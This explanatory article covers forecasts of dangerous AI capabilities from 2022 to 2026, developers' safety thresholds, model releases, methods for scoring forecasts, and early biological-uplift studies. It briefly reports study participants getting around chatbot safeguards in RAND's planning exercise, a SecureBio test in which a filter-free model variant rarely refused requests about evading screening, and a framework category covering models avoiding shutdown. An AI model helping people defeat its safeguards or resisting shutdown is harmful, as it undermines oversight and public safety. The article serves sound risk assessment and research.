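# How forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities have held up against model releases, 2022 to 2026

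## Dangerous capability forecasts and the models released from 2022 to 2026

A dangerous capability forecast is an estimate of when an AI model will be able to contribute to severe harm, or of how likely that is. Most concern weapons (above all biological ones), cyberattacks, or the manipulation of opinion. They multiplied after November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT and millions of people began to use large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it. Company leaders made forecasts in public testimony and interviews, scientists in surveys, governments in foresight reports, and AI developers in their safety documents. Many of the forecast dates have now passed.

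A dangerous capability is an ability of a model that could contribute to severe harm. One example is the ability to find an unknown flaw in a bank's software and write a program that exploits it, without human guidance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which governs how the company handles such abilities, counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Nearly all of these abilities also have good uses. For example, the bank's security staff could use the same ability to find the flaw and fix it.

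Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other resources alone, usually the internet. In an invented example, 40 of 100 biology students can complete a laboratory procedure with a search engine, and 55 of another 100 can complete it with a search engine and a chatbot, so the uplift is 15 percentage points. Because uplift is a comparison, a model can contain a lot of information about viruses and still provide very little uplift if the students already have a textbook with the same information.

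A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has decided in advance to require stronger safeguards. For instance, a developer might decide that once a model can take over a small company's network unaided, only vetted customers may use the model.

### What a model can do and what people will do with it

A forecast that somebody will have used an AI model to make a known pathogen by 2026 needs much more to come true than a forecast that a model will be able to guide a novice through making one. Somebody has to want to make the pathogen, get hold of materials and a laboratory, get past the model's safeguards, and avoid arrest for long enough to finish. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials as a barrier, though not an absolute one, and acknowledges that the company's tests of ability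 "can't definitively predict real-world misuse".

A forecast about ability can come true without making the news, so a year with no reported misuse is weak evidence that models lack the ability. A forecast about misuse can also fail because a developer believed it and added safeguards that prevented the attack. Nor does harm show that a model has reached a capability threshold, since a fraudster can do real damage with a chatbot far below any of them.

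Safeguards also widen the gap between what a model can do and what most people can do with it. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to anyone. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. A forecast that AI will be able to do something dangerous could therefore be right about the model but wrong about the product most people use, and forecasters have seldom specified which they meant.

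### How safety frameworks work

Many forecasts since 2023 either refer to a developer's capability threshold or are easiest to check against one, so the policies that set these thresholds matter here. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the third major version of a voluntary framework that the company first adopted in September 2023. OpenAI published the first version of its own framework in December 2023. Both companies follow broadly the same procedure of setting a threshold, testing new models against it, and adding safeguards if a model has reached it or if they cannot rule out that it has.

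OpenAI begins with threat models, which are accounts of how an ability could lead to a particular harm. It tracks an ability only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, out of reach without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In April 2025 the company tracked biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the use of models to speed up AI research. It no longer tracked persuasion, which the 2023 version had covered. Each area has two levels. A model at High significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and a model at Critical creates an unprecedented kind of threat. Each model is rated separately in each area. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra, its flagship of November 2026, Critical for cybersecurity but High for biology and for self-improvement.

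For biology and chemistry, a model is at High if it can provide "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "novice" actors that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". A novice is "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", and "counterfactual" means compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold, as worded in February 2026, covers AI systems that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background to make or acquire a chemical or biological weapon and then use it, if the weapon could well cause a catastrophe. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of a basic background. In May 2025 the threshold was called CBRN-3 and covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

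The two definitions could classify the same model differently. OpenAI asks whether a novice could create a known threat. Anthropic also asks whether the novice could deploy it, and whether the result could be a catastrophe. OpenAI uses 2021, before ChatGPT, as its baseline, so anything people have since learned to do with chatbots counts towards the threshold. Anthropic's wording contains no date. Neither company gives a number. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objects that High could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. The objection is a good one and applies equally to Anthropic's "significantly", so neither definition sets a precise point at which a model crosses the threshold.

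The cybersecurity levels are no more exact. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws still unknown to a program's makers) in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only the goal.

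The developer then tests the model and reports the results in a system card, which also describes the model's safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), for a model that helps with biological research, is a fairly typical example. OpenAI ran six biology tests. In one, the model had to repair 108 published laboratory procedures after testers had inserted errors into them. In another, scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 procedures from their own work, altered them, and set three questions about what had gone wrong in each. Two other tests had pass marks: 50% correct at picking out proteins that bind to a target, and an 80% win rate against a free tool for designing DNA sequences. From the overall results, OpenAI concluded that the model was at High but below Critical.

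The High threshold is about what novices can do, but none of the six tests puts a novice in a laboratory. OpenAI therefore has to judge whether a model that answers hard questions about failed experiments would also enable a novice to make a weapon. It acknowledges that its biology assessments rest on hard-to-test assumptions about how somebody would make such a weapon.

Outsiders sometimes test the model too. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes one such test, by a biosecurity group. SecureBio received access on 26 October 2026, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch. OpenAI supplied several variants of the model, including one without any biological safeguards, so that the testers could examine the model's ability and its safeguards separately. When OpenAI switched off the separate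 filters that normally surround the model, an early variant rarely refused requests on SecureBio's test about evading screening. OpenAI then sent a corrected variant that refused them all.

The company makes the decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the process. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. At the Critical level, the 2025 text requires safeguards during development, and development must halt until the company has specified which safeguards would suffice. Safeguards vary by model. An ordinary chatbot relies mostly on training to refuse certain requests, plus filters that block dangerous answers. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated questions about biology and relied mainly on restricting who could use it.

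Developers often practice precautionary activation, switching on safeguards because they cannot rule out that a model has reached the threshold. The policy Anthropic had in 2025 required stronger safeguards when a model reached the threshold, and also whenever the company had not established that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, the company chose to treat the model as High in biology while stating that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice in the way the threshold describes. Such an announcement is weaker than a finding that the model has the capability, but news reports can easily miss the difference.

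OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said the company could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. By 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the model met the threshold.

Developers also change their thresholds. Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, twice in the spring of 2025, and again in February 2026, when it separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. OpenAI replaced its 2023 framework in April 2025. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework again in August 2026 because models were approaching or reaching the Critical levels. A 2023 forecast that models would soon be "high risk" therefore refers to a definition that may no longer be in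 use.

### Who makes the forecasts

Company leaders, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, see models months before the public does. Their commercial interests could bias their forecasts in either direction, since a warning can advertise how powerful a product is and a reassurance can discourage regulation.

Safety teams inside the same companies write the frameworks and run the tests. At OpenAI, this work included forecasting from the start, and the company's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out processes to "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect against catastrophic risks". These teams tend to look only a model or two ahead, which makes their forecasts easier than most. They also help decide whether a model has reached the threshold they forecast, so they partly judge their own forecasts.

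Subject experts, such as virologists, biosecurity specialists and computer security researchers, know which steps of a task defeat beginners, but they may have no special insight into how fast AI models improve. Superforecasters are generalists who generally lack that subject knowledge but have a record of accurate forecasts in past tournaments. The term comes from the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose team competed in a tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011. Most of the questions in that tournament concerned world politics and economics over a year or less, so only a record of forecasts about AI can show whether the same skill carries over.

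Governments have intelligence that nobody else has, and some run institutes that test models before release. Their foresight reports usually describe scenarios or use words such as "likely", and rarely give exact probabilities. Sceptics hold that the warnings go beyond the evidence. Some doubt that the models are as capable as their makers claim. Others accept that they are, but think that a lack of hands-on skill, materials or motive will remain the obstacle. The claim that something will not happen soon is also a forecast, and can be wrong. The groups overlap, since a virologist may work for an AI company and a sceptic may run a laboratory.

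### The releases

The table lists the main releases for checking the forecasts. It includes only models that changed what the public could use or what a developer was willing to state about danger. It leaves out many others, including those from Google and the Chinese developers.

| Date | Model | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Brought large language models to a mass public |
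| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | The leading model when many of the early warnings appeared |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | Reasons step by step before answering; still below High for biology that June |
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | First model under ASL-3, Anthropic's stronger set of safeguards |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | First model that OpenAI treated as High for biology |
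| 7 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Withheld from the general public as too disruptive |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Fable 5 was the first model of the Mythos class for general use |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | First OpenAI model at Critical for cybersecurity |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | Anthropic's newest model for approved organisations, with Fable 5.2 as its public form |
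| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and self-improvement |

"Release" means different things in different rows. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is dated 7 April, but only a handful of organisations could use the model then, because Anthropic considered no existing safeguards sufficient for wider access. The public version followed in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). An ability can also exist before any release. OpenAI had an Astra model four weeks before its customers did, and could not rule out that the model had Critical hacking ability. A forecast with a deadline at the end of August 2026 would resolve differently depending on which of these two dates counted.

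## How to score a past forecast

Scoring a forecast takes six steps. The scorer collects statements by a rule set beforehand, records what each person said, chooses the level of evidence the statement is about, defines what counts as the outcome, gives a verdict, and notes how the verdict could be wrong. The scorer should make as many of these choices as possible before looking at what happened, because someone who knows the outcome can usually find a reading that makes the forecaster look wise or foolish.

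### Collecting the statements

People remember the forecasts that were strikingly right or badly wrong. A record built from memory would leave out most of the forecasts that were off by a year or so, and readers couldn't tell from it how large a typical error is.

One way to avoid cherry-picking is to score every forecast from a closed source, such as all the answers to one survey. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades all of them a year later without changing the wording. It counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025. But closed sources are narrow, and would leave out a chief executive's testimony to a parliament. The alternative is to search with fixed terms and dates, and keep every result that names an ability and a deadline. A search covers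 more people and is often the only option for public warnings, but it favours whatever journalists thought worth reporting.

If a company leader gives the same warning in five interviews, it is better to count it once, at its earliest date, and to record any later change of date as a revision. Counting it five times would give one opinion five times the weight.

Forecasts whose deadlines have not yet passed can bias a score whether they are left out or counted. Suppose that in 2023 one expert expected an ability in 2025 and another expected it in 2030, and that it arrived in 2026. A scorer who accepts only expired deadlines drops the 2030 forecast and finds that experts expected the ability too early. A scorer who accepts any forecast whose event has already happened also gets a biased result, because events that arrive early are counted at once and late ones are not counted until they happen.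 It is therefore worth counting both ways and distrusting a result that appears in only one of the counts. Survey questions with a common deadline avoid the problem, since all the forecasts fall due on the same day, but they tend to be short-term. Of the 172 questions in a large forecasting tournament held in 2022, only 38 had known outcomes when the organisers wrote the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament*, and all 38 concerned the near future.

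### Recording what the person said

The scorer copies the forecast's exact words, because headlines often turn "a model might help" into "AI will". It is just as important to record the date. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran a survey on what AI would achieve in 2025, and OpenAI announced its model o3 while the survey was still open. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 ranked forecasters who answered before the announcement and 275 who answered after it. o3 raised the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, from 2% to about 24%. Epoch AI, a research group that analysed the results, found that the median (middle) forecast was about 30 percentage points too low before the announcement and about 10 too high after it. If the dates were ignored, these errors would partly cancel, and the forecasters would look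 more accurate than either group was.

Deadlines are often vague. "Within two to three years" could mean two years or three. The fairest reading is the one most generous to the speaker, which is three years for a warning and two for a reassurance that nothing will happen in that time. The scorer should record any probability the speaker gave, without inventing one if it is missing.

A scorer also needs to record any condition attached to a forecast, because the forecast applies only if that condition is met. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts from LEAP, a recurring survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The median expert expected Americans to report $25 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI for 2026 if AI progress was slow, and $31 billion if it was rapid. But "slow" and "rapid" describe progress up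 to 2030, so a scorer who has the 2026 losses in early 2027 will not yet know which forecast to compare them with.

"Could" has two meanings in forecasts. In "this model could guide a novice through the procedure", it describes an ability, which a scorer can check like any other claim. In "an attack could happen next year", it means only that an attack is possible, so a year without an attack does not contradict the forecast. "May" nearly always has this second meaning.

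Scoring a hedged statement such as "there is a substantial risk" as a flat prediction is unfair to a speaker who meant one chance in five. Converting "substantial risk" into, say, 30% allows a numerical score, but the scorer chose the number, not the speaker. Some government bodies publish a scale that gives each word a range of percentages, and the scorer should use that scale for their forecasts. Leaving hedged statements unscored is fair to the speaker but lets anyone keep issuing warnings without ever being marked wrong. The worst policy is to credit a warning if the event happens and excuse it if not, because that makes everyone who warns look like a good forecaster.

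Hedged statements are best judged in groups, separately from firm ones, because one unfulfilled warning proves almost nothing. Suppose someone warned of a substantial risk of each of ten unrelated events, and none happened. If "substantial" meant 20%, the chance of that is about 11% (0.8^10). If it meant 30%, the chance is about 3%. Ten unfulfilled warnings therefore make it hard to believe that "substantial" meant a high probability.

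### Choosing the level of evidence

A level of evidence is the kind of evidence the scorer uses to determine the outcome. There are five levels, and the same forecast can be right at one and wrong at another.

| Level of evidence | What the scorer looks at | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | A model's results on a fixed set of tasks | Real tasks are messier |
| Measured uplift | A study comparing people with and without the model | Studies are often small, and newer models come out before the results do |
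| Developer's declaration | An announcement that a model has reached a threshold, or that the company cannot rule it out | The company applies its own definition |
| Recorded misuse | Reports of real people using a model for an attack | Undetected cases are missing |
| Harm at scale | Deaths or losses above a stated figure | Such events are rare, and their causes are hard to establish |

Inferring harm from a test score requires an argument connecting the two. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* considers what developers' hacking tests imply about the overall risk from cyberattacks, and notes that few published risk models explain how hacking abilities might cause harm. Until more do, a high test score should count as the outcome only for forecasts about test scores or the ability the test measures.

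Declarations also need a note on whether they were precautionary. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that the company was planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk. This planning assumption would support a forecast that OpenAI would treat its models as dangerous, but it would be weak evidence for a forecast that they were dangerous.

Even definitions of large-scale harm differ. In the LEAP survey, the threshold for a major harm event was 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage from an AI-driven event. The median expert gave such an event a 62% chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. An AI-driven accident that killed 60 people would pass this threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

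The forecaster's words should decide whether a forecast is judged at a low level, such as test scores, or a high one, such as mass harm. If the wording leaves this open, the low level favours people who warn and the high level favours sceptics, so it is more honest to give a verdict for each than to choose between them.

### Fixing what counts as the outcome

A dispute in June 2026 shows how much a forecast's score can depend on a few words. Between 19 May and 10 June, LEAP forecasters estimated when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028 and 50% by 2030.

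The US government appeared to do this two days after the survey closed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an export-control directive of 12 June that suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers. An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), called the directive the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models. According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July.

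The Forecasting Research Institute decided that the directive did not count because the question was about restricting a release, and the models were already out. Fable 5 had been on general release for three days. If the same directive had arrived on 8 June, it would probably have resolved the question years before the experts' median date. The ruling fits Fable 5 better than Mythos 5, which only a limited group of customers could use. Someone could argue that Mythos 5 had not yet been publicly released, although Anthropic itself had chosen to withhold it.

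OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, is harder to score. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, reported that the company had limited the model's release at the administration's request, and that Sam Altman had told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". About 20 partners received the strongest version on 26 June, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, reported that the public release followed on 9 July. This time the government did act before the public release, but the executive order behind the review made participation voluntary. The government therefore restricted the model only if "restrict" includes a request that a company feels obliged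 to accept, as well as a binding order. Under that definition, the experts' median date was about four years too late.

Small differences between questions can also change the date of an outcome. Two questions on the prediction market Manifold were about the first AI system to qualify for ASL-3, Anthropic's stronger set of safeguards. *When will there first be an AI system that qualifies as ASL-3?* uses the day the model finished training. *When will there first be a credible report that an AI system...* uses the day of the first credible public report. If a model finished training in March and the first such report came in May, the first question would resolve to March and the second to May.

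When a survey or market has an official ruling, the scorer should normally use it, because the participants answered under the official rules and the scorer cannot change them to suit a verdict. A ruling can be correct and still miss what people cared about, as many will feel about the June directive, so the scorer should also note any other reasonable reading that would change the verdict. A remark in an interview has no official rules, so the scorer has to write them, preferably before checking the outcome.

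### Giving the verdict

A forecast was too slow if the event came before the forecast date, on time if it came near that date, and too fast if it came later or not at all. "Slow" and "fast" describe the pace of progress the forecaster expected, so a forecast of 2030 for an event that happened in 2026 was too slow.

The scorer has to define "near" as a number. A margin that grows with the length of the forecast works better than a fixed one, because an error of six months is large in a one-year forecast but trivial in a ten-year forecast. One reasonable choice is a quarter of the time between the statement and the forecast date, which gives a forecast made in 2022 for 2026 a margin of one year on either side. For a forecast of a score on a fixed day, the equivalent is an error of up to a quarter of the rise that took place. A quarter is arbitrary, but any fraction will do if the scorer sets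 it in advance.

Some graders also give partial credit, which can change a forecaster's score considerably. The State of AI Report graded the predictions it made in 2025 as two hits, five partial hits and three misses. Its score is 20% if only full hits count and 45% if each partial hit earns half a point. Graders can often avoid partial credit by splitting a prediction into its parts and scoring each part as a hit or a miss.

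A score should take into account any range the forecaster gave. If a government restricts a release in 2027 in a way that clearly counts, LEAP's median expert will have predicted too late a date. But the same expert gave a one-in-four chance of such a restriction by 2028, so the outcome would be only mildly surprising.

The last step is to write down the best reason to think the verdict is wrong. The State of AI Report grades its own predictions, which is a reason for suspicion, but it publishes a justification for each grade so that readers can dispute it. Many doubtful points would not change the verdict, so it helps to check whether a particular one would.

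### A worked example: the AI Digest survey for 2025

The AI Digest survey is a good one to score because its organisers wrote the questions in advance and gave them all the same deadline, 31 December 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) gives the question wording and the background that respondents saw. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 people, mostly through X and a newsletter. According to Epoch AI, 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines that beat human workers at every task by 2030. The results are therefore about people who already expected fast progress, and cannot show how virologists or the general public would have done.

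Five questions concerned the best score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Score given at the start | Median forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research problems (1 is a strong reference solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | On time |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real faults in Python software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
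| Cybench | Professional hacking-competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| OSWorld | Simple jobs on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | Too slow |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | On time |

A forecast counts as on time here if it missed by no more than a quarter of the actual rise. Epoch AI did not use this rule and called the SWE-bench and OSWorld forecasts fairly close, which is reasonable because both fall just outside the margin. The OSWorld forecast would have been on time under the outcome Epoch AI first gave, 66.3%, but Epoch AI later corrected that to 72.6%. OSWorld's makers also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the scores at the start and end of the year come from partly different tests.

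Cybench is the only one of the five that measures a dangerous capability directly. A full entry for it looks like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact wording | "What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?" |
| Date | 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 |
| Deadline | 31 December 2025 |
| Forecast | 62% (median) |
| Level of evidence | Test score |
| Outcome | 82% |
| Verdict | Too slow |
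| How it could be wrong | Respondents saw an outdated starting score, and the final result covers 39 of the 40 tasks |

Anthropic had reproduced only 39 of the 40 Cybench tasks, and its model Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of them, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence by Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey. The criteria for *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?*, a prediction market on the same question, specify the original 40. On all 40 tasks, the model would score 80% if it failed the missing one and 82.5% if it solved it, and the forecast would have underestimated progress in both cases.

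The starting score matters more. The organisers told respondents that the best model stood at 35%, but a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1, which Binksmith and colleagues acknowledge they had not known. The median respondent expected a rise of 27 points. Adding the same rise to 45% would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the error. So part of what looks like a failure to foresee progress came from not knowing about progress that had already happened. Some respondents also reasoned that companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. Epoch AI thinks they gave this too much weight and that too few respondents extended the existing trend.

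An outdated starting figure also affected a question outside the safety field, about the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. The starting figure of $4.7 billion was months old, and Epoch AI puts the true one at about $6.4 billion. Most of the error remains after this correction, since respondents who expected revenue to triple would still have forecast only about $19 billion. On the remaining question, about how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, respondents forecast 2%, and the outcome was about 0.6%.

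Respondents could also add a range that they were 80% sure would contain the outcome. If people judged their own uncertainty well, about 80% of the ranges across many questions would contain the outcome. The actual share was 70% for Cybench, 58% for revenue, and 87% for SWE-bench. These results are weaker evidence than they look, because all the respondents to a question share one outcome, so a single surprise can make many ranges wrong at once.

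### Comparing the forecasts with simple baselines

A forecast is only useful if it is more accurate than a guess anybody could make without thinking. The two obvious baselines are that nothing will change and that the current trend will continue.

The median respondent easily beat a forecast of "no change" on all five benchmarks. On Cybench, the respondent missed by 20 points, while a forecast that the score would stay at 35% would have missed by 47. But this baseline is easy to beat only where things change quickly. For rare events, "nothing will happen" is nearly always right, so a sceptic who says every year that there will be no AI-assisted mass attack may score very well without knowing anything about AI. The State of AI Report argues that a coin flip is the wrong comparison for its own record because many of its predictions were of unusual events.

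Comparing a forecast with the trend is a stricter test, but the result depends on which trend the scorer chooses. For OSWorld, the organisers listed scores of 12.24% in April 2024 and 24.5% at the end of that year. A straight line through the two scores rises about 1.5 points a month and gives roughly 43% for the end of 2025. The median forecast of 60% was much closer to the outcome of 72.6%. But the score had also doubled in about eight months, and another year of growth at that pace gives 69%, which is closer still, although no percentage can keep doubling for long. Two scores are too few to show whether the trend is a line or a curve, so they can't settle whether the respondents did better than the trend. The scorer has to choose the form of the trend before seeing the outcome, ideally from similar tests.

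Some forecasts simply extend a trend. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gives a median forecast of 169 for the end of 2026 on an index that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. The best score was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year. An outcome close to 169 will be good evidence that the trend held, but it will not show that Cotra had any insight beyond it.

### The questions about OpenAI's risk levels

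The other four safety questions were about what a developer would declare. Respondents gave the probability that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models in each of the four areas of its 2023 framework. One area, model autonomy, covered a model's ability to act on its own, for instance by improving itself or avoiding shutdown.

The usual measure for forecasts like these is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a perfect score is zero.

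| Change in OpenAI's rating | Median probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, Low to Medium | 60% | Yes | (1 − 0.60)² = 0.16 |
| CBRN, Medium to High | 30% | Yes | (1 − 0.30)² = 0.49 |
| Model autonomy, Low to Medium | 65% | Yes | (1 − 0.65)² = 0.1225 |
| Persuasion, Medium to High | 40% | Void | None |

The median forecasts' three scores average 0.2575. That is very slightly worse than having no opinion and always forecasting 50%, which scores 0.25 whatever happens. A fully confident forecast of "no change" would have scored 1, the worst possible result.

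Nearly two thirds of the total comes from CBRN. Under the 2023 framework, a model could reach High either by enabling an expert to develop a new kind of threat or by enabling someone with basic training to create a CBRN threat. Epoch AI found that many respondents had focused on the first criterion and rightly thought it difficult to meet. They did not expect models to help people with basic training enough to meet the second, but OpenAI's later models appear to have met it.

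The average score of 0.2575 is weak evidence of the respondents' skill. If the median on CBRN had been 32% instead of 30%, the average would have been 0.248, slightly better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. A more basic problem is that probabilities this close to 50% cannot score well on average, even when they are exactly right. If an event has probability *p*, a forecaster who says *p* scores (1 − *p*)² with probability *p* and *p*² otherwise, for an average of *p*(1 − *p*). For 60%, 30% and 65%, this is 0.24, 0.21 and 0.2275, with a mean of 0.226, which is only 0.024 better than answering 50% every time. If those probabilities were exactly right and the events were independent, there was still a 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.65, or about 12%, chance that all three would happen.

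The three questions were not independent. They all depended on one company's ratings of the same family of models in the same year, and a strong new model could raise several ratings at once. The evidence is therefore closer to one or two observations than to three. A scorer would need dozens of questions, about different companies and abilities, to show that a group of forecasters did better or worse than chance.

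The outcome of the CBRN question is also open to dispute. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to mark it ambiguous, because OpenAI's new framework of April had dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from the category and covered only biological and chemical threats. The final ruling was yes, which is defensible because the new High level, like the old one, is about helping people with basic training. But the category had narrowed, and when OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology, in July 2025, it did so as a precaution. A copy of the question on Metaculus, *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st*, was still unresolved in July 2026. If the answer is yes, the forecasts score worse than coin flips. They score much better than coin flips if the question is void (the other two average 0.141) or if the answer is no (all three average 0.124).

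The persuasion question is void because OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025. OpenAI never reported a High rating by the deadline, so a scorer who read the question literally could answer no. That would bring the average for all four questions down to 0.233, and the respondents would beat the coin. But it would reward them for a company's decision to stop rating persuasion, which is not evidence of how persuasive the models were. The scorer also should not replace the missing rating with a persuasion study found afterwards, because there are many and it would be easy to pick one that gives the preferred answer. It is better to leave the question out of the average but keep it in the table, marked void. If developers tend to drop categories just as their models approach the threshold, most voided forecasts will be ones that were about to come true, and a scorer can notice this only by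 keeping count of the voids.

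## How early studies that found no biological uplift have aged

In January 2024, RAND and OpenAI each published a study of whether chatbots help people plan a biological attack. Neither found a statistically significant difference between people who had a chatbot and people who had only the internet. These results do not rule out an effect, because a study can be too small to detect one. They also apply only to the models tested, which developers have since replaced several times.

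### RAND's planning exercise

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, asked 12 teams of three researchers to act as groups planning an attack. Three teams worked on each of four invented scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had a chatbot that was current in summer 2023, called LLM A or LLM B. The teams had seven weeks, and each person could work up to 80 hours. Eight experts in biology and security then scored each plan from 1 (entirely unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

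The plans made with the internet alone averaged 3.52, and those made with a chatbot averaged 3.30. If chatbots had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64), so the difference was not statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold. None of the plans was good enough for an effective attack, and Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning one was beyond the models of that summer.

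The study was too small to rule out some uplift. The paper estimates that its sample could detect a change of about one point, and that detecting a change of 0.22 would have required ten times as many teams. Its published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. So the chatbots could have raised the average plan's score from 3.5 to 4.3, which is still poor, without the study finding a significant effect. The paper also states that its results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

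Refusals are another reason for caution. LLM A refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to Google. LLM B was more willing to answer, but its users lost time getting around its safeguards and checking its answers. Testing both products with their safeguards on is reasonable for finding out what ordinary customers could do in 2023. But Mouton and colleagues did not test a model without safeguards, so their results are much weaker evidence of what the underlying models could have done for someone who had removed them.

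A team's members seem to have mattered more than whether it had a chatbot. Three extra teams, all with chatbots, worked on one of the scenarios. Two of them knew little about biology or chatbots, and they produced the worst and third-worst of the 15 plans. The third team was skilled at getting past safeguards, and its plan scored highest, at 5.24. But that team got its biology mainly from scientific papers, and its plan was not put through the expert discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

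### OpenAI's GPT-4 study

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger study with shorter tasks. It involved 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group could also use GPT-4. Participants worked alone for up to five hours on five written tasks, which covered the stages of an attack from idea to release. The graders did not know who had used GPT-4.

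On a ten-point accuracy scale, the experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than the experts without it, and the students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than the students without it. The gains in completeness were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these differences was significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. The company concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift", though it also thought the model might help experts find information about biological threats.

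The experts used a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary version, so these figures don't establish that chatbots help experts more than students. About 10% of the students' conversations contained a refusal or a technical error, compared with about 1% of the experts'. The students may have gained less because they knew less biology, because the model refused to help, or by chance.

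### What a study of this size can detect

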